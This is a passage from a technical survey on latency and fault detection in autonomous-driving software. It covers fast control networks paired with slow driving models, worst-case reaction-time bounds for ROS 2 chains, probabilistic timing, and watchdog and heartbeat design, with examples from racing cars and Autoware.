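Another approach keeps the large, slow model and adds a small, fast network that issues the commands. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this with LMDrive, an open VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The simulator advances in 50 ms ticks, but LMDrive takes 89 ms per run, so it runs on every second tick and repeats its last command in between.

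In the new design, the large model adds a frame to its stored context every 200 ms. At every tick, the small network combines this context with the current camera image to produce a path, which takes 32 ms including image processing. The context is at most three ticks, or 150 ms, behind. During training, Li, Gong and colleagues hid a random number of the newest frames from the context so that the small network learned to fill the gap from the current image.

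The design was tested on 32 short routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Version | New commands | Test runs | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 10 Hz | 2 | 37.0% | 28.8 |
| Fast network on every second tick | 10 Hz | 1 | 82.1% | 34.0 |
| Fast network on every tick | 20 Hz | 2 | 94.0% | 32.9 |

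The fast network completed far more of the route. Running it on every tick instead of every second tick increased completion further and cut red-light violations by a third, but it didn't raise the driving score. Repeat runs of the same version differed by up to 1.6 points, so the gap between 34.0 and 32.9 means little. The gain over LMDrive is larger than 1.6 points, though it is based on only two runs of each.

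Collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometer. Li, Gong and colleagues blame the training data, which came from short routes in one town with little dense traffic. On routes of several kilometers in another town, their system completed 85% of the distance but scored 3.0, compared with 6.0 for LMDrive, which barely moved.

*AutoMoT* (2026) divides the work in a similar way and reduces the time per step from 117 to 37 ms. The 37 ms figure excludes the reasoning part because the path network reuses that part's stored results. Refreshing those results still takes 80 ms.

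### Fitting the computation to the time available

Pei and colleagues' SlackDrive, described earlier, adjusts the computation to meet a fixed deadline by changing how many image tokens the model processes. On an idle machine, the model takes 54 ms with 135 tokens, 84 ms with 432 and 226 ms with all of them. Planning scores at these settings are 63, 81 and 88.

SlackDrive keeps a running average $\mu$ of the ratio of measured to idle run time, and a measure $\sigma$ of how far recent ratios differed from the average. A setting with idle time $L_0$ is allowed if

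$$L_0(\mu + \kappa\sigma) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the deadline and $\kappa$ sets the safety margin. Suppose the deadline is 130 ms, recent runs took 1.4 times as long as on an idle machine, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 1. The predicted times are then 81, 126 and 339 ms, so SlackDrive uses 432 tokens. If the average ratio rises to 1.7, the 432-token setting would take 151 ms, and SlackDrive drops to 135 tokens.

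When the computer is busiest, SlackDrive uses the setting most likely to cause a collision to help meet the deadline. In a comparison of 10,439 recorded scenes, 1,133 led to a collision with 135 tokens but not with 432, while the reverse happened in 74.

SlackDrive also predicts each run from recent ones. It did worse than the best fixed setting when Pei and colleagues simulated random load spikes. It would not predict a rare stall like the 98 ms one described in the section on sharing processors.

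The scoring makes some competing methods look worse than they are. Late plans score zero, and five competing methods scored zero with a 180 ms deadline because they take 182 or 188 ms even on an idle machine. A fixed setting of 432 tokens scored 81.1 in the same test, only 2.2 points below SlackDrive. The paper also gives two different results for the 130 ms deadline, but the gains are similar, at 14 and 15 points.

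Weng and Yun use a much smaller network than the models above and switch it between two image sizes. Each size has its own batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values, and the two sizes share all other layers. Reducing width and height to 75% leaves 56% of the pixels and reduces the computation roughly in proportion.

In their test with long delays, seven of 12 simulated drives had a collision when the car used full-size images with a 150 ms delay throughout. With smaller images and a 100 ms delay, three did. When the car used the larger, slower setting only near traffic lights, there were no collisions, and about as few red-light violations as with full-size images throughout. But the delays were artificial, and nobody has shown that a large driving model would benefit in the same way.

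### Fast commands from an old picture

The main objection to separating reasoning from control is that the commands arrive on time but are based on old images of the road. How serious this is depends on whether the fast component also receives the current image. If it only follows the last planned path, it can't react to a pedestrian who steps out after the camera captured the images used to plan that path. A fast network that also receives the current image can brake for the pedestrian, even if the stored reasoning is still based on a clear road.

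*AutoMoT* reports that slightly outdated context had only a minor effect on planning. The results of Li, Gong and colleagues also suggest that a car can drive with context up to 150 ms old, although the high collision rate makes this weak evidence of safety. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2 m in 150 ms. If the reasoning took 944 ms, as Alpamayo does on the Jetson Thor, the car would travel 13 m before the first new result, so the finding may not hold for delays that long.

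Many of these studies can't test the objection. Some score planned paths on recordings, where a plan has no effect on what happens next. Closed-loop tests let the car act on its plans, but many simulators pause while the model computes. In the test by Li, Gong and colleagues, a full step took 58 ms of real time, too long for a 50 ms tick, but the simulator waited for it.

| Study | How it tested driving | Did delay affect the drive? |
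|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, *Trailblazer-F* | Recorded scenes, and a comparison of paths during one low-speed overtaking maneuver | No |
| Hu and colleagues, split ORION | Path error and predicted collisions | No |
| Pei and colleagues | Recorded scenes | Only through a zero score for late plans |
| Li, Liang and colleagues | Recorded drives and closed-loop simulation | Probably not |
| Li, Gong and colleagues | Closed-loop simulation | Only through old context |
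| Weng and Yun | Closed-loop simulation | Yes, through an added delay |

*DriveWLA* (2026) ran the same driving model through 436 simulated scenarios twice, once with the simulator paused during computation and once with it running. Each plan took 1.73 seconds, including the time to render and prepare the images. The driving score fell from 41.5 to 29.4 when the simulator kept running. The car completed less of its routes and drove less comfortably, but its scores for avoiding collisions and keeping a safe time gap rose. It may have met fewer hazards because it covered less distance.

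In that test, cutting the refinement steps from ten to five, the fastest setting, saved 0.12 seconds but lowered the score whether or not the simulator paused. When a plan takes well over a second to compute, saving a tenth of a second may not be worth a worse path.

*DrivingBench* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on a real Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they computed. The fastest, OpenAI's Astra, took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a motion command. By then, the car had typically driven about 4 m since Astra's last image was taken, which implies roughly walking pace. At 50 km/h, it would cover 68 m in 4.9 seconds.

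Stopping the car while the model computes avoids acting on an old image, but it can slow steering. Anthropic's Fable took a median of 22.2 seconds per command and drove in a stop-and-go pattern. The Corolla's power steering turned the wheels only once the car was rolling, so a steering change took about 4 seconds from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds on the move. The delay made turns particularly difficult.

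## Proving and measuring how late a chain can be

Most of the running times in the previous section are averages from particular tests. To show that a car will always brake in time, engineers need an upper limit on the delay that also holds for drives nobody has measured. This limit must include the waits between programs, which can be longer than the programs' own running times.

### Four ways to measure lateness

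A task's response time is the time from when it becomes ready until it finishes. It includes any wait for the processor but doesn't depend on how old the task's input is.

Reaction time is the time from an outside event, such as a pedestrian stepping off the curb, to the first output that takes it into account. It includes the wait for the next sensor reading and every wait between tasks. Data age is the time since the sensor reading behind the output the car is currently using, so it peaks just before a newer output replaces that one. Time disparity is the gap between the capture times of the oldest and newest readings used for one output.

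Suppose a single task reads a sensor every 100 ms and delivers its output 20 ms later. Its response time is always 20 ms. If an event happens just before a reading, the reaction time is also 20 ms, but an event just after a reading is not picked up until the next one, so the reaction time can reach 120 ms. The data behind each output are 20 ms old when the output appears and 120 ms old when the next one replaces it.

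The maximum reaction time and the maximum data age are both 120 ms here, because each contains one full 100 ms gap. In 2023, Günzel and colleagues proved that the two maxima are equal for a broad class of chains. *End-To-End Timing Analysis and Optimization of Multi-Executor ROS 2 Systems* (Teper, Betz and colleagues, 2024) showed that this also holds for its model of ROS 2, so a single bound covers both.

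Time disparity can shrink while data age grows. Suppose the software combines a camera image captured at 0 ms with a lidar sweep captured at 90 ms and produces an output at 150 ms. The disparity is 90 ms and the lidar data are 60 ms old. If the software instead pairs the image with the previous sweep, captured 10 ms before the image, the disparity drops to 10 ms but the lidar data are 160 ms old.

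Papers also use these terms differently. Sobhani and Kim (2025), in *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, use "response time" for a whole chain, from the moment the sensor task is due to run until the actuator task finishes. This definition excludes the time an event waits for the sensor, up to 100 ms with a 10 Hz lidar.

### A chain of 110 ms that can take 340 ms

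Suppose three tasks each run on their own timer, and each reads the newest result of the one before.

| Task | Period | Longest response time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 100 ms | 60 ms | 160 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 40 ms | 140 ms |
| Control | 30 ms | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Total | | 110 ms | 340 ms |

The response times add up to 110 ms, but a pedestrian may appear just after perception has read its input. Perception then reads the next input up to 100 ms later and finishes within another 60 ms. If planning started just before that result arrived, the result waits up to 100 ms for planning's next run, which takes up to 40 ms. Control can add 30 ms of waiting and 10 ms of work. For a chain of tasks with periods $T_i$ and longest response times $R_i$, the maximum reaction time $L$ therefore satisfies

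$$L \le \sum_i (T_i + R_i)$$

which gives 340 ms. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.7 m in that time, compared with 1.5 m in 110 ms.

This standard bound goes back to Davare and colleagues, who used it in 2007 to choose task periods for car electronics. It assumes that every task runs once in every period, reads its input when it starts and writes its output when it ends. It also assumes that each new value overwrites the last instead of joining a queue, and that the response times are true upper limits. Engineers must add any time that messages spend in transit. *End-To-End Timing Analysis in ROS2* (Teper, Günzel and colleagues, 2022) points out that such analyses were made for periodic tasks that can interrupt each other. They don't fit ROS 2, where messages start many callbacks and a running callback blocks the others in its executor.

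The bound allows for any offset between the timers, so engineers can lower it by fixing the offset. If planning's timer always fires 60 ms after perception's, the perception result is always ready and the bound drops to 240 ms. Starting planning when perception's message arrives has the same effect. If a message also started control, the bound would be 210 ms, but the brakes and steering would get new commands only ten times a second.

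### How to prove a bound for ROS 2

Casini, Blaß and colleagues published the first such proof for ROS 2 in *Response-Time Analysis of ROS 2 Processing Chains under Reservation-Based Scheduling* (2019). They model the software as a graph with arrows from each callback to the callbacks it triggers. The engineer specifies the maximum number of times each timer and sensor can fire in an interval of any given length, and the worst-case execution time of each callback. The operating system guarantees each executor a share of a processor.

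The next step is to bound the interference, which is the time that other callbacks can take before the one in question runs. In the executor example from the section on sharing processors, a 5 ms obstacle check shared an executor with a 5 ms position timer, a 15 ms logging callback and a 30 ms display update. Suppose the timer fires every 20 ms, the other three callbacks are triggered at most once every 100 ms, and the executor has a core to itself. If the obstacle check takes at most $C$, and every other callback $j$ takes at most $C_j$ and has period $T_j$, the bound is the smallest $R$ for which

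$$R = C + \sum_j \left( \left\lfloor \frac{R - C}{T_j} \right\rfloor + 1 \right) C_j$$

The expression in parentheses is the number of times callback $j$ can fire before the obstacle check starts. Since $R$ appears on both sides, the engineer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until $R$ stops changing. If every callback runs once, $R$ is 55 ms. But the position timer can fire three times before the check starts, which raises $R$ to 65 ms. That leaves time for a fourth firing, which raises $R$ to 70 ms. Repeating the calculation gives 70 ms again, so that is the bound. In the schedule shown earlier, the check took 54 ms.

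The sum includes every other callback in the executor, even those with lower priority. Casini and colleagues therefore concluded that giving a message-driven callback a higher priority does not improve its bound in the default executor.

The last step is to combine the callbacks into a chain. If one callback sometimes finishes late, its messages can reach the next callback in bursts, which cause more interference and make other callbacks late. The method first calculates all the response times assuming no variation, then works out the bursts they could cause and recalculates until the response times stop changing. It then adds up the response times and message delays along the chain. On an overloaded computer, the response times may keep growing, and then there is no bound.

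Casini and colleagues applied this to the navigation software of a wheeled robot, using sensor rates and the longest running times observed in a case study at Bosch. The software existed only for the original ROS, so they were predicting the delays of a version that did not yet exist. Triggering each step with messages instead of timers reduced the bound on delay by 80 ms, exactly one sensor period. When sensor readings arrived more than about 150 ms off schedule, timers gave the smaller bound, because bursts of messages delayed one another.

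A proof like this applies only to the software version it describes. In the version that Casini and colleagues analyzed in 2019, a timer waited for at most one lower-priority callback. In a later survey, Casini and colleagues explain that newer releases make timers wait for the executor's next round, so the 2019 limit for timers doesn't apply to those releases. Proofs can also contain mistakes. The 2019 team later corrected the formula for chains and recalculated the robot example, although its conclusions stayed the same.

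### Including the timers inside a chain

The 2019 proof covers chains of callbacks that trigger one another, but Autoware's chains also contain timers that read whatever data is available. The 2022 analysis by Teper and colleagues was the first to bound reaction time and data age for such chains in ROS 2. It applies when a single executor runs all the callbacks.

Let $S$ be the sum of all the callbacks' worst-case execution times, the longest one executor round can last. A callback that receives a message runs in the next round, so it adds at most $S$ to the chain's latency. A timer with period $T$ and execution time $C$ adds at most $T - C + 2S$, because it can fire just after a round has begun and have to wait for the next one.

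In one of Teper and colleagues' test systems, $S$ was 180 ms. The chain began with a sensor timer with a period of 360 ms and a run time of 10 ms, which could add 710 ms. The four message-driven callbacks that followed could add another 720 ms. The bound was therefore 1,430 ms, but the longest observed delay was 550 ms.

When the computer was overloaded, the bound (1,160 ms) was much closer to the observed delay (1,090 ms). Every callback then ran in every round, as assumed in the proof, so a tight bound can be a sign that the computer is badly overloaded.

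Another experiment used a simple driving system with a varying number of cameras, each of which added 10 ms of work to a 100 ms cycle. Each new camera lengthened the delay by 10 ms up to five cameras, and by 70 ms beyond six. In theory, six cameras filled the cycle exactly, and a simulation predicted a short delay. But the simulation left out ROS 2's overhead, which was enough to push the real system into an overload from which it did not recover.

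### A lower bound and a slower car

Real driving software uses many executors, and the 2024 analysis by Teper and colleagues extended the proof to them. Each executor runs one callback at a time on its own core. The proof adds up the longest wait and the longest running time of every callback in the chain. A message queue can add a long delay, because if it holds up to five messages, a new message may have to wait five rounds.

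Teper and colleagues used the formula to search for better settings. They could change how nodes share executors, how often timers fire, whether timers or messages go first, and whether a callback waits while its messages are sent. They tested the results on the Technical University of Munich's software for the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a racing series for driverless cars. They ran the software in simulation on a server and recorded about 70,000 lidar-to-controller delays for each configuration.

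| Configuration | Mean | Longest measured | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 157 ms | 312 ms | 836 ms |
| Lowest bound | 187 ms | 379 ms | 416 ms |
| Lowest measured maximum | 150 ms | 250 ms | 420 ms |
| Lowest mean | 146 ms | 309 ms | 494 ms |

The largest reported reductions were 50.2% in the bound on delay, 19.8% in the measured maximum and 7.2% in the mean, but each came from a different configuration. The configuration that halved the bound increased the mean delay by 19% and the measured maximum by 21%.

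The search minimized the formula's bound, which assumes that every callback in the chain meets its worst conditions at once. A setting can therefore lower the bound by removing a rare delay while adding a small delay to every run. The bound can also drop because the new setting is easier to analyze, even if the true worst case hardly changes. The measurements can't separate these two effects, because nobody knows the true worst case of either configuration.

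The configuration with the lowest measured maximum looks like the best choice. Its bound is only 1% above the lowest bound, and it is faster than the original both on average and at its slowest.

### Delays from message transport

These proofs assume the time to deliver a message is known. But the middleware's threads need processor time to send and receive messages, and they compete with the driving software for it. *End-To-End response-time analysis of DDS-based real-time applications* (Sciangula, Casini and colleagues, December 2025) added these threads to the analysis. DDS is the messaging standard that ROS 2 uses by default.

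They tested the method on the Autoware reference system, whose 19 callbacks imitate Autoware's lidar processing. For every chain tested, the bound and the longest of 50,000 measured delays differed by at most 25%. The test conditions favored close agreement, because the team kept the processor cores free of other work and made every message 3 kB, while a real lidar sweep can be 1.8 MB. The bound also depends on the longest sending and receiving delays they measured, so it is only as reliable as those measurements.

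This analysis and the 2024 one lead to opposite conclusions about how callbacks should send messages. In both sets of measurements, delays were shorter when the callback sent the message itself than when it used a separate thread. Sciangula and colleagues also calculated a lower bound for direct sending, but Teper and colleagues calculated a higher one, probably because in their formula the sending time lengthens every executor round and is counted repeatedly along the chain. Sciangula and colleagues' formula instead adds more uncertainty for the separate thread. An engineer who compares only the bounds could therefore choose the slower setting.

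### Delays where sensor data meet

A program that combines data from several sensors needs a rule for when to start. Sobhani and Kim distinguish three rules, and Autoware uses all of them. The program can run on a timer, wait until it has new data from every source, or start as soon as any source delivers something new.

Suppose a camera delivers an image every 50 ms and a lidar delivers a sweep every 100 ms, both starting at 0 ms. A pedestrian first appears in the image from 50 ms. A program that starts on any new input can use that image immediately, but it has to combine it with the sweep from 0 ms, so the time disparity is 50 ms. A program that waits for new data from both sensors doesn't start until 100 ms. Its inputs then match in time, but it reacts to the pedestrian 50 ms later, and it stops producing results if either sensor fails.

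Sobhani and Kim turn these rules into equations and use a solver to choose the start time of every task. The solver can minimize reaction time, time disparity or other measures, and its results show how much improving one worsens another. The output is a fixed timetable, so the method suits computers that run tasks on a fixed timetable and software whose execution times stay within their assumed limits. It is less useful for the default ROS 2 executor, which decides what to run as messages arrive.

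### Tracing a running system

Engineers also measure delays directly, and Yano and Azumi list several tools for this. ros2_tracing records when events happen, such as the start and end of a callback or the publication of a message. CARET links these events along a chain to show where the time went. TILDE tracks which sensor readings each message depends on, so it can report stale data and missed deadlines while the software is running.

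Software can record when a sensor took a reading, but not when a pedestrian stepped off the curb. The 2022 method by Teper and colleagues therefore attaches two timestamps to each message, one for the current sensor reading and one for the reading before it. The time since the current reading is the data age, and the time since the previous reading is the longest possible reaction time, because in the worst case the event happened just after that previous reading.

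A trace can miss part of the delay. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* measures response time from the lidar's own timestamp, or from when Autoware receives the data if the lidar doesn't provide one. In the second case, any delay inside the sensor or its cable goes unrecorded. The same guide lists reference rates from 2023, such as 10 Hz for perception results and 33 Hz for control commands, but no reference response times. Rates alone can't show whether data is old, as the example of a growing lidar queue showed.

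### Why the longest delay observed is not the longest possible

Even a long test can miss rare delays. If none of 70,000 independent measurements exceeds a limit, an engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 23,000 would exceed it. A 20 Hz lidar produces 72,000 sweeps an hour, so the test can't rule out an average of about three longer delays per hour of driving.

Measurements from a single drive aren't independent either. In the three-task chain, perception and planning have the same period, so the gap between their timers is set when the programs start. If planning starts 60 ms after perception, no delay will exceed 240 ms, however long the test lasts. After a restart, planning might run just before each perception result arrives, and the delay could approach 340 ms. If the programs run on two computers whose clocks drift apart, the timing can change from good to bad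 during a drive.

Restarting the software many times and testing it under heavy load can reveal more of these cases. But no number of tests proves that the engineer has found the worst one, so the engineer needs an upper bound on the delay.

### The case against a single worst-case number

The main complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too high to be useful. The original racing software had a bound of 836 ms but never took longer than 312 ms in the test. With a 500 ms deadline, an engineer who relied on the bound would reject the software and might switch to a less accurate detector for no benefit.

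The bounds can also be too low. Teper and colleagues used the longest running times they had measured as worst-case execution times. The formula's result is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if no run can take longer than those times. Its generous allowances for waiting don't necessarily make up for an underestimated running time.

GPUs make it harder to prove how late a chain can be. These proofs model processor cores, so they count the time a callback waits for the GPU as part of its running time. But that wait depends on which other callbacks are using the GPU, including callbacks on other cores. If an engineer measures each program alone and puts those times into the formula, the bound can be too low.

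The calculations are still useful for comparing designs. They showed that triggering the robot's planner by message would save a full sensor period, and they can show when one more camera would overload a computer. They also run quickly; the one by Sciangula and colleagues took less than two seconds for all 24 chains in the Autoware reference system.

### Probabilistic bounds

Engineers can estimate how likely a program is to exceed each running time, instead of giving a single limit. This estimate is called a probabilistic worst-case execution time. For example, they might state that a detector takes longer than 80 ms in at most one run in a million. At ten runs a second, that allows one slow run about every 28 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, it allows 36 an hour, so whether the figure is acceptable depends on what happens after each slow run.

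Engineers usually estimate such small probabilities by extrapolating from the slowest runs they have recorded. This assumes the recordings represent the conditions in which the car will drive. A new neural network, a hotter computer or a busier city can make the estimate wrong.

Many calculations also assume that slow runs are independent. Suppose 1% of frames are late and the car is in danger only if three in a row are late. If the frames were independent, the chance of this would be one in a million. But suppose all the late frames come from crowded junctions, where the car spends 2% of its time and half of all frames are late. The chance of three in a row is then about one in 400, or 2,500 times as high.

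Yano and Azumi propose modeling running time as a function of the scene and using probability only for the remaining variation, such as interference from other programs. They list this as an open problem. Most of the variation between scenes isn't random once the number of objects or lidar points is known. Suppose a tracker takes 20 ms plus 0.5 ms for each object, so it takes 30 ms with 20 objects and 70 ms with 100. If most recordings come from quiet streets, a probability distribution makes 70 ms look extremely rare, but at a crossing with 100 people the tracker takes that long on every frame.

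### Gaps between theory and practice

In a July 2026 paper, Yano and Azumi, who also work for the Autoware developer TIER IV, find five gaps between classical timing theory and the software in a self-driving car.

| | Classical theory | Self-driving software |
|---|---|---|
| What has a deadline | The task that the scheduler runs | A whole chain, although ROS 2 schedules callbacks |
| What engineers must limit | Response time | Also reaction time, data age and time disparity |
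| What tasks compete for | The processor | Also GPUs, memory and message transport |
| How running times vary | Little, within known limits | A lot, with the scene and the load |
| How safety fits in | Handled separately | Depends on backups and emergency maneuvers |

Researchers have worked on each of these gaps, mostly one at a time. A few methods bound two measures at once, such as time disparity and end-to-end latency, but Yano and Azumi know of none that covers all the requirements of one car.

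Most timing models assume that a task delivers its output when it finishes, but a ROS 2 callback can publish a message at any point while it runs. The next callback may then start on another core before the first has finished, which a proof based on that assumption doesn't allow for. Yano and Azumi suggest writing each task as a function that returns its output at the end, so that the programming interface enforces the assumption.

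### From missed deadlines to the emergency stop

Yano and Azumi begin their main argument by noting that self-driving software needs so much computing power that it has to run on fast processors with caches, many cores and GPUs. As described earlier, running times on such hardware vary too much for either a worst-case figure or a measured maximum to serve as a practical limit, so engineers can't rule out rare missed deadlines.

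This reasoning is weakest on how much of the variation is unavoidable. Sinha and colleagues removed nearly all of the variation by keeping a network's work on the GPU, but only for a fixed workload. The conclusion seems right for current software such as Autoware.

If the software sometimes misses deadlines, safety depends on what the car does after a miss, so Yano and Azumi want the strictest timing guarantee for the minimal-risk maneuver. Its timing is easier to guarantee than that of the whole driving system. In their Autoware example, the emergency stop tracks the car's position by dead reckoning, which uses the car's own motion and needs no lidar map or object detector. But the emergency stop runs its own copies of the planning and control programs, which still need reliable limits on their running times.

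They also want the timing analysis to cover the change from normal driving to the maneuver. It should show that the car detects early enough that it is about to miss a deadline, that the switch works, and that the emergency programs then meet their own deadlines. If the car switches too readily, it will make needless stops. In the fleet of 1,000 cars above, stopping after every slow run would mean 36 stops an hour.

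The deadline for normal driving must leave time for the backup to take over. In the earlier example, a car at 40 mph with an obstacle 40 m ahead had to begin braking within 0.96 s. Suppose engineers set the deadline for the normal software at 0.9 s, and the backup needs another 0.15 s to take over and apply the brakes. If the car switches only after the deadline has passed, braking begins at 1.05 s and the car hits the obstacle, even though the backup met its specification. The normal deadline can be no later than 0.81 s, unless the car can detect the problem before the deadline passes.

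## Noticing that a component has failed

A car can switch to its backup only after a monitor has detected that the normal software failed. Until then, the brakes and steering keep following old commands or get none. How quickly a monitor can detect a failure depends on what the failure looks like from outside the program.

### Four ways to fail

| Failure | What other programs observe | Detector |
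|---|---|---|
| Crash | Messages stop and the process is gone | Notice of process exit |
| Hang | Messages stop but the process remains | Heartbeat |
| Late output | Correct messages arrive too late | Deadline supervision |
| Wrong output | Messages arrive on time with wrong content | Plausibility or comparison check |

When a program crashes, the operating system registers that its process has ended and can notify a supervisor almost immediately. Programs on other computers get no such notice, so they can't tell a crash from a cut cable.

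A program hangs when its process still exists but makes no progress, for example because two threads are each waiting for the other to release a lock. To detect this, engineers have the program send a small message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals to a watchdog that raises an alarm when the messages stop. The loop that does the work must send the heartbeat itself, because a separate thread could keep sending it while the rest of the program is stuck.

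A program that runs late may still send every heartbeat on time. Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. Which delays it detects depends on where the checkpoints are. In the earlier example of a lidar program with an unlimited queue, every sweep took the usual 120 ms to process while the results grew older. A limit on processing time would miss that problem, but a limit measured from the sweep's capture time would catch it.

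Wrong output is the hardest failure to detect because the error shows only in the content. A plausibility check compares a result with physical limits or earlier results. A pedestrian who moves 3 m between two frames 100 ms apart would be running at 30 m/s, so at least one of the positions must be wrong. A comparison check compares the result with a second source, such as radar. This helps only if the two sources fail independently, which two copies of one neural network don't, because they make the same mistake on the same image. If two sources disagree, a third may be needed to tell which is wrong.

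In *HALO*, Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) rated how often each kind of failure affected the driverless race car they programmed for the Indy Autonomous Challenge. Heartbeats, the easiest detector to build, covered the rarest kind, in which a program crashes or hangs. They expected this no more than once a season, because simulation usually exposed such bugs first. Bad or missing data occurred at least once a week, and unsafe decisions based on healthy data could occur every time the car was on the track.

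### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, derives from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems. *The safe and effective application of probabilistic techniques in safety-critical systems* (Agrawal et al., 2020) explains that IEC 61508 is based on the premise that engineers can rarely reduce risk to zero, and that it sets an allowable failure probability for each of four safety levels. ISO 26262 has its own levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could prevent it.

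The standard also limits how long a car may take to deal with a fault. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault occurring to a hazard arising if nothing is done. Detection and reaction must both fit inside it:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{react}} \le T_{\text{interval}}$$

The time between a fault and possible harm depends on the fault and the road. Suppose a car is travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) with 0.85 m between its side and the edge of its lane. If steering commands stop just before a bend with a radius of 200 m and the wheels stay straight, the car reaches the edge of the lane after about 1 s. On a straight road, the same fault might do no harm for several seconds. If the controller instead sends a wrong command that accelerates the car sideways at 5 m/s², the car reaches the edge in 0.6 s. Wrong output can therefore leave less time than missing output, and it is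 also harder to detect.

Suppose the car's planner sends a heartbeat every 100 ms, a watchdog raises an alarm after three missed beats, and a backup needs another 100 ms to take over. If the planner crashes just after sending a beat, the alarm comes 300 ms later, and the car goes 400 ms without fresh commands, travelling about 7.2 m. If the planner crashes just before a beat is due, the gap is 300 ms, or 5.4 m. A watchdog that runs on its own 100 ms timer can add up to 100 ms to either gap.

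A gap of 400 ms fits within the 1 s available in the bend and leaves the backup 0.6 s to steer the car back. In the earlier example of an obstacle 40 m ahead, the car had to begin braking within 0.96 s, so if the planner crashes just as the obstacle comes into view, the backup has 0.56 s left to detect it and apply the brakes.

### Shorter timeouts and false alarms

A shorter timeout detects crashes sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose a working planner sends ten heartbeats a second, or 36,000 an hour, and each has an independent 1% chance of arriving late or getting lost.

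| Missed beats before alarm | Longest gap in commands | Distance at 17.9 m/s | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ms | 3.6 m | 360 an hour |
| 2 | 300 ms | 5.4 m | 3.6 an hour |
| 3 | 400 ms | 7.2 m | One every 28 hours |
| 4 | 500 ms | 9.0 m | One every 2,800 hours |

Waiting for one more missed heartbeat lets the car travel another 1.8 m before the failure is detected. It would make false alarms a hundred times rarer if late heartbeats were independent, but the benefit is usually smaller because they tend to occur in clusters. For example, if the operating system pauses the planner for 350 ms, at least three heartbeats in a row are late.

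Sending heartbeats more often doesn't solve this problem, because the timeout still has to be longer than a healthy program's longest pause. With a heartbeat every 20 ms, a watchdog that waits for three missed beats reacts within 60 ms, but a 98 ms stall like the one Sinha and colleagues measured would trigger a false alarm. Engineers need the timing bounds from the previous section to choose the timeout.

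Harder and colleagues chose a different timeout for each signal. Their car stops after 10 seconds without a radio heartbeat from the pits or 25 seconds without race-flag data. These timeouts are long enough for the car to drive through gaps in radio coverage. It may go only 500 ms without a satellite position. At 40 m/s it covers 20 m in that time, the longest distance they considered safe for it to drive using a position estimated from its other sensors.

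Numbering the heartbeats lets the watchdog count how many it missed. If beat 41 follows beat 38, the program is running but two messages were lost. If nothing follows beat 38, the watchdog can only wait. In one recorded run, the program that selects the best position data crashed, and the watchdog waited 500 ms to rule out a delayed message before it took over that program's work.

The watchdog can fail too. On this car, the watchdog and the program that brings the car to a stop send each other heartbeats. Harder and colleagues still list their design's assumption that the monitors work as a limitation.

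### Programs that report their own failure

Sagmeister and colleagues design their racing software for 75 m/s, a speed at which a car travels 37.5 m in 500 ms. The software can often avoid waiting for a timeout because each module checks its own inputs and regularly reports its state as OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE. A module that can no longer produce useful output reports STALE and stops publishing.

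A watchdog combines the modules' reports into one and marks a module as STALE if its reports stop. Every 20 ms, a state machine (a program that moves between a fixed set of modes) reads the combined report and decides whether the car should continue or make one of three kinds of stop. It treats a crashed module the same as one with no valid data, so it needs fewer rules.

The Abu Dhabi track incident described in the first section tested this design. The program that estimates the car's position was still running, so it reported STALE itself, and the controller did the same immediately afterwards, so the failure reached the state machine without a timeout.

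Even with its programming mistake, the state machine needed only two cycles, or 40 ms, compared with 300 ms in the heartbeat example. The mistake still matters because it was in the code that handles failures, which runs much less often than the driving code. The car also had a second way to detect the failure. A separate process passes commands to the brakes and steering, and starts emergency braking by itself if those commands stop arriving. A worse mistake in the state machine would probably have delayed the braking without preventing it.

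Self-reporting can't replace the watchdog, because a program that hangs can't report that it has hung. Self-reporting also depends on each developer writing the input checks correctly. Sagmeister and colleagues reduce the risk of mistakes in these checks with shared library functions that detect timeouts and publish each module's state.

### Fault handling in ROS 2 and AUTOSAR

Both racing teams had to write their own watchdogs because ROS 2, unlike AUTOSAR Adaptive, doesn't include one. AUTOSAR Adaptive is a middleware standard from a consortium of carmakers and suppliers. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (Hegerath, Klüner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two against 33 requirements collected from nine software architects at the car-parts supplier ZF. ROS 2 met 13 and AUTOSAR Adaptive met 23.

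| Requirement | ROS 2 Jazzy | AUTOSAR Adaptive R24-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Report faults to a common manager | Yes | Yes |
| Let programs read the current faults | No | Yes |
| Wait before confirming a fault | No | Yes |
| Link faults that have a common cause | No | Yes |
| Check that periodic functions are still running | No | Yes |
| Check execution time limits | No | Yes |
| Check that steps run in the right order | No | Yes |

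A fault manager is a central program that tracks active faults. AUTOSAR's fault manager can wait to confirm a fault until it has lasted for a set time or occurred a set number of times, much as the watchdog in the example waits for three missed beats. It can also link related faults. In the Abu Dhabi incident, one crash put two other modules into the STALE state, and a manager that linked the three could have reported them as one problem.

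AUTOSAR's deadline supervision checks the time between checkpoints in a program. AUTOSAR also checks the order of steps, which can catch a different mistake, such as a tracker that skips matching new detections to old ones and finishes unusually early.

The results somewhat exaggerate the practical difference. Hegerath and colleagues relied on specifications and documentation rather than tests, and weighted every requirement equally, although developers can add some missing features with a small library. ROS 2 also has a messaging option that notifies a program when the next message on a topic is overdue. This can reveal that a sender has stopped sending messages, but it can't measure how long a callback ran.

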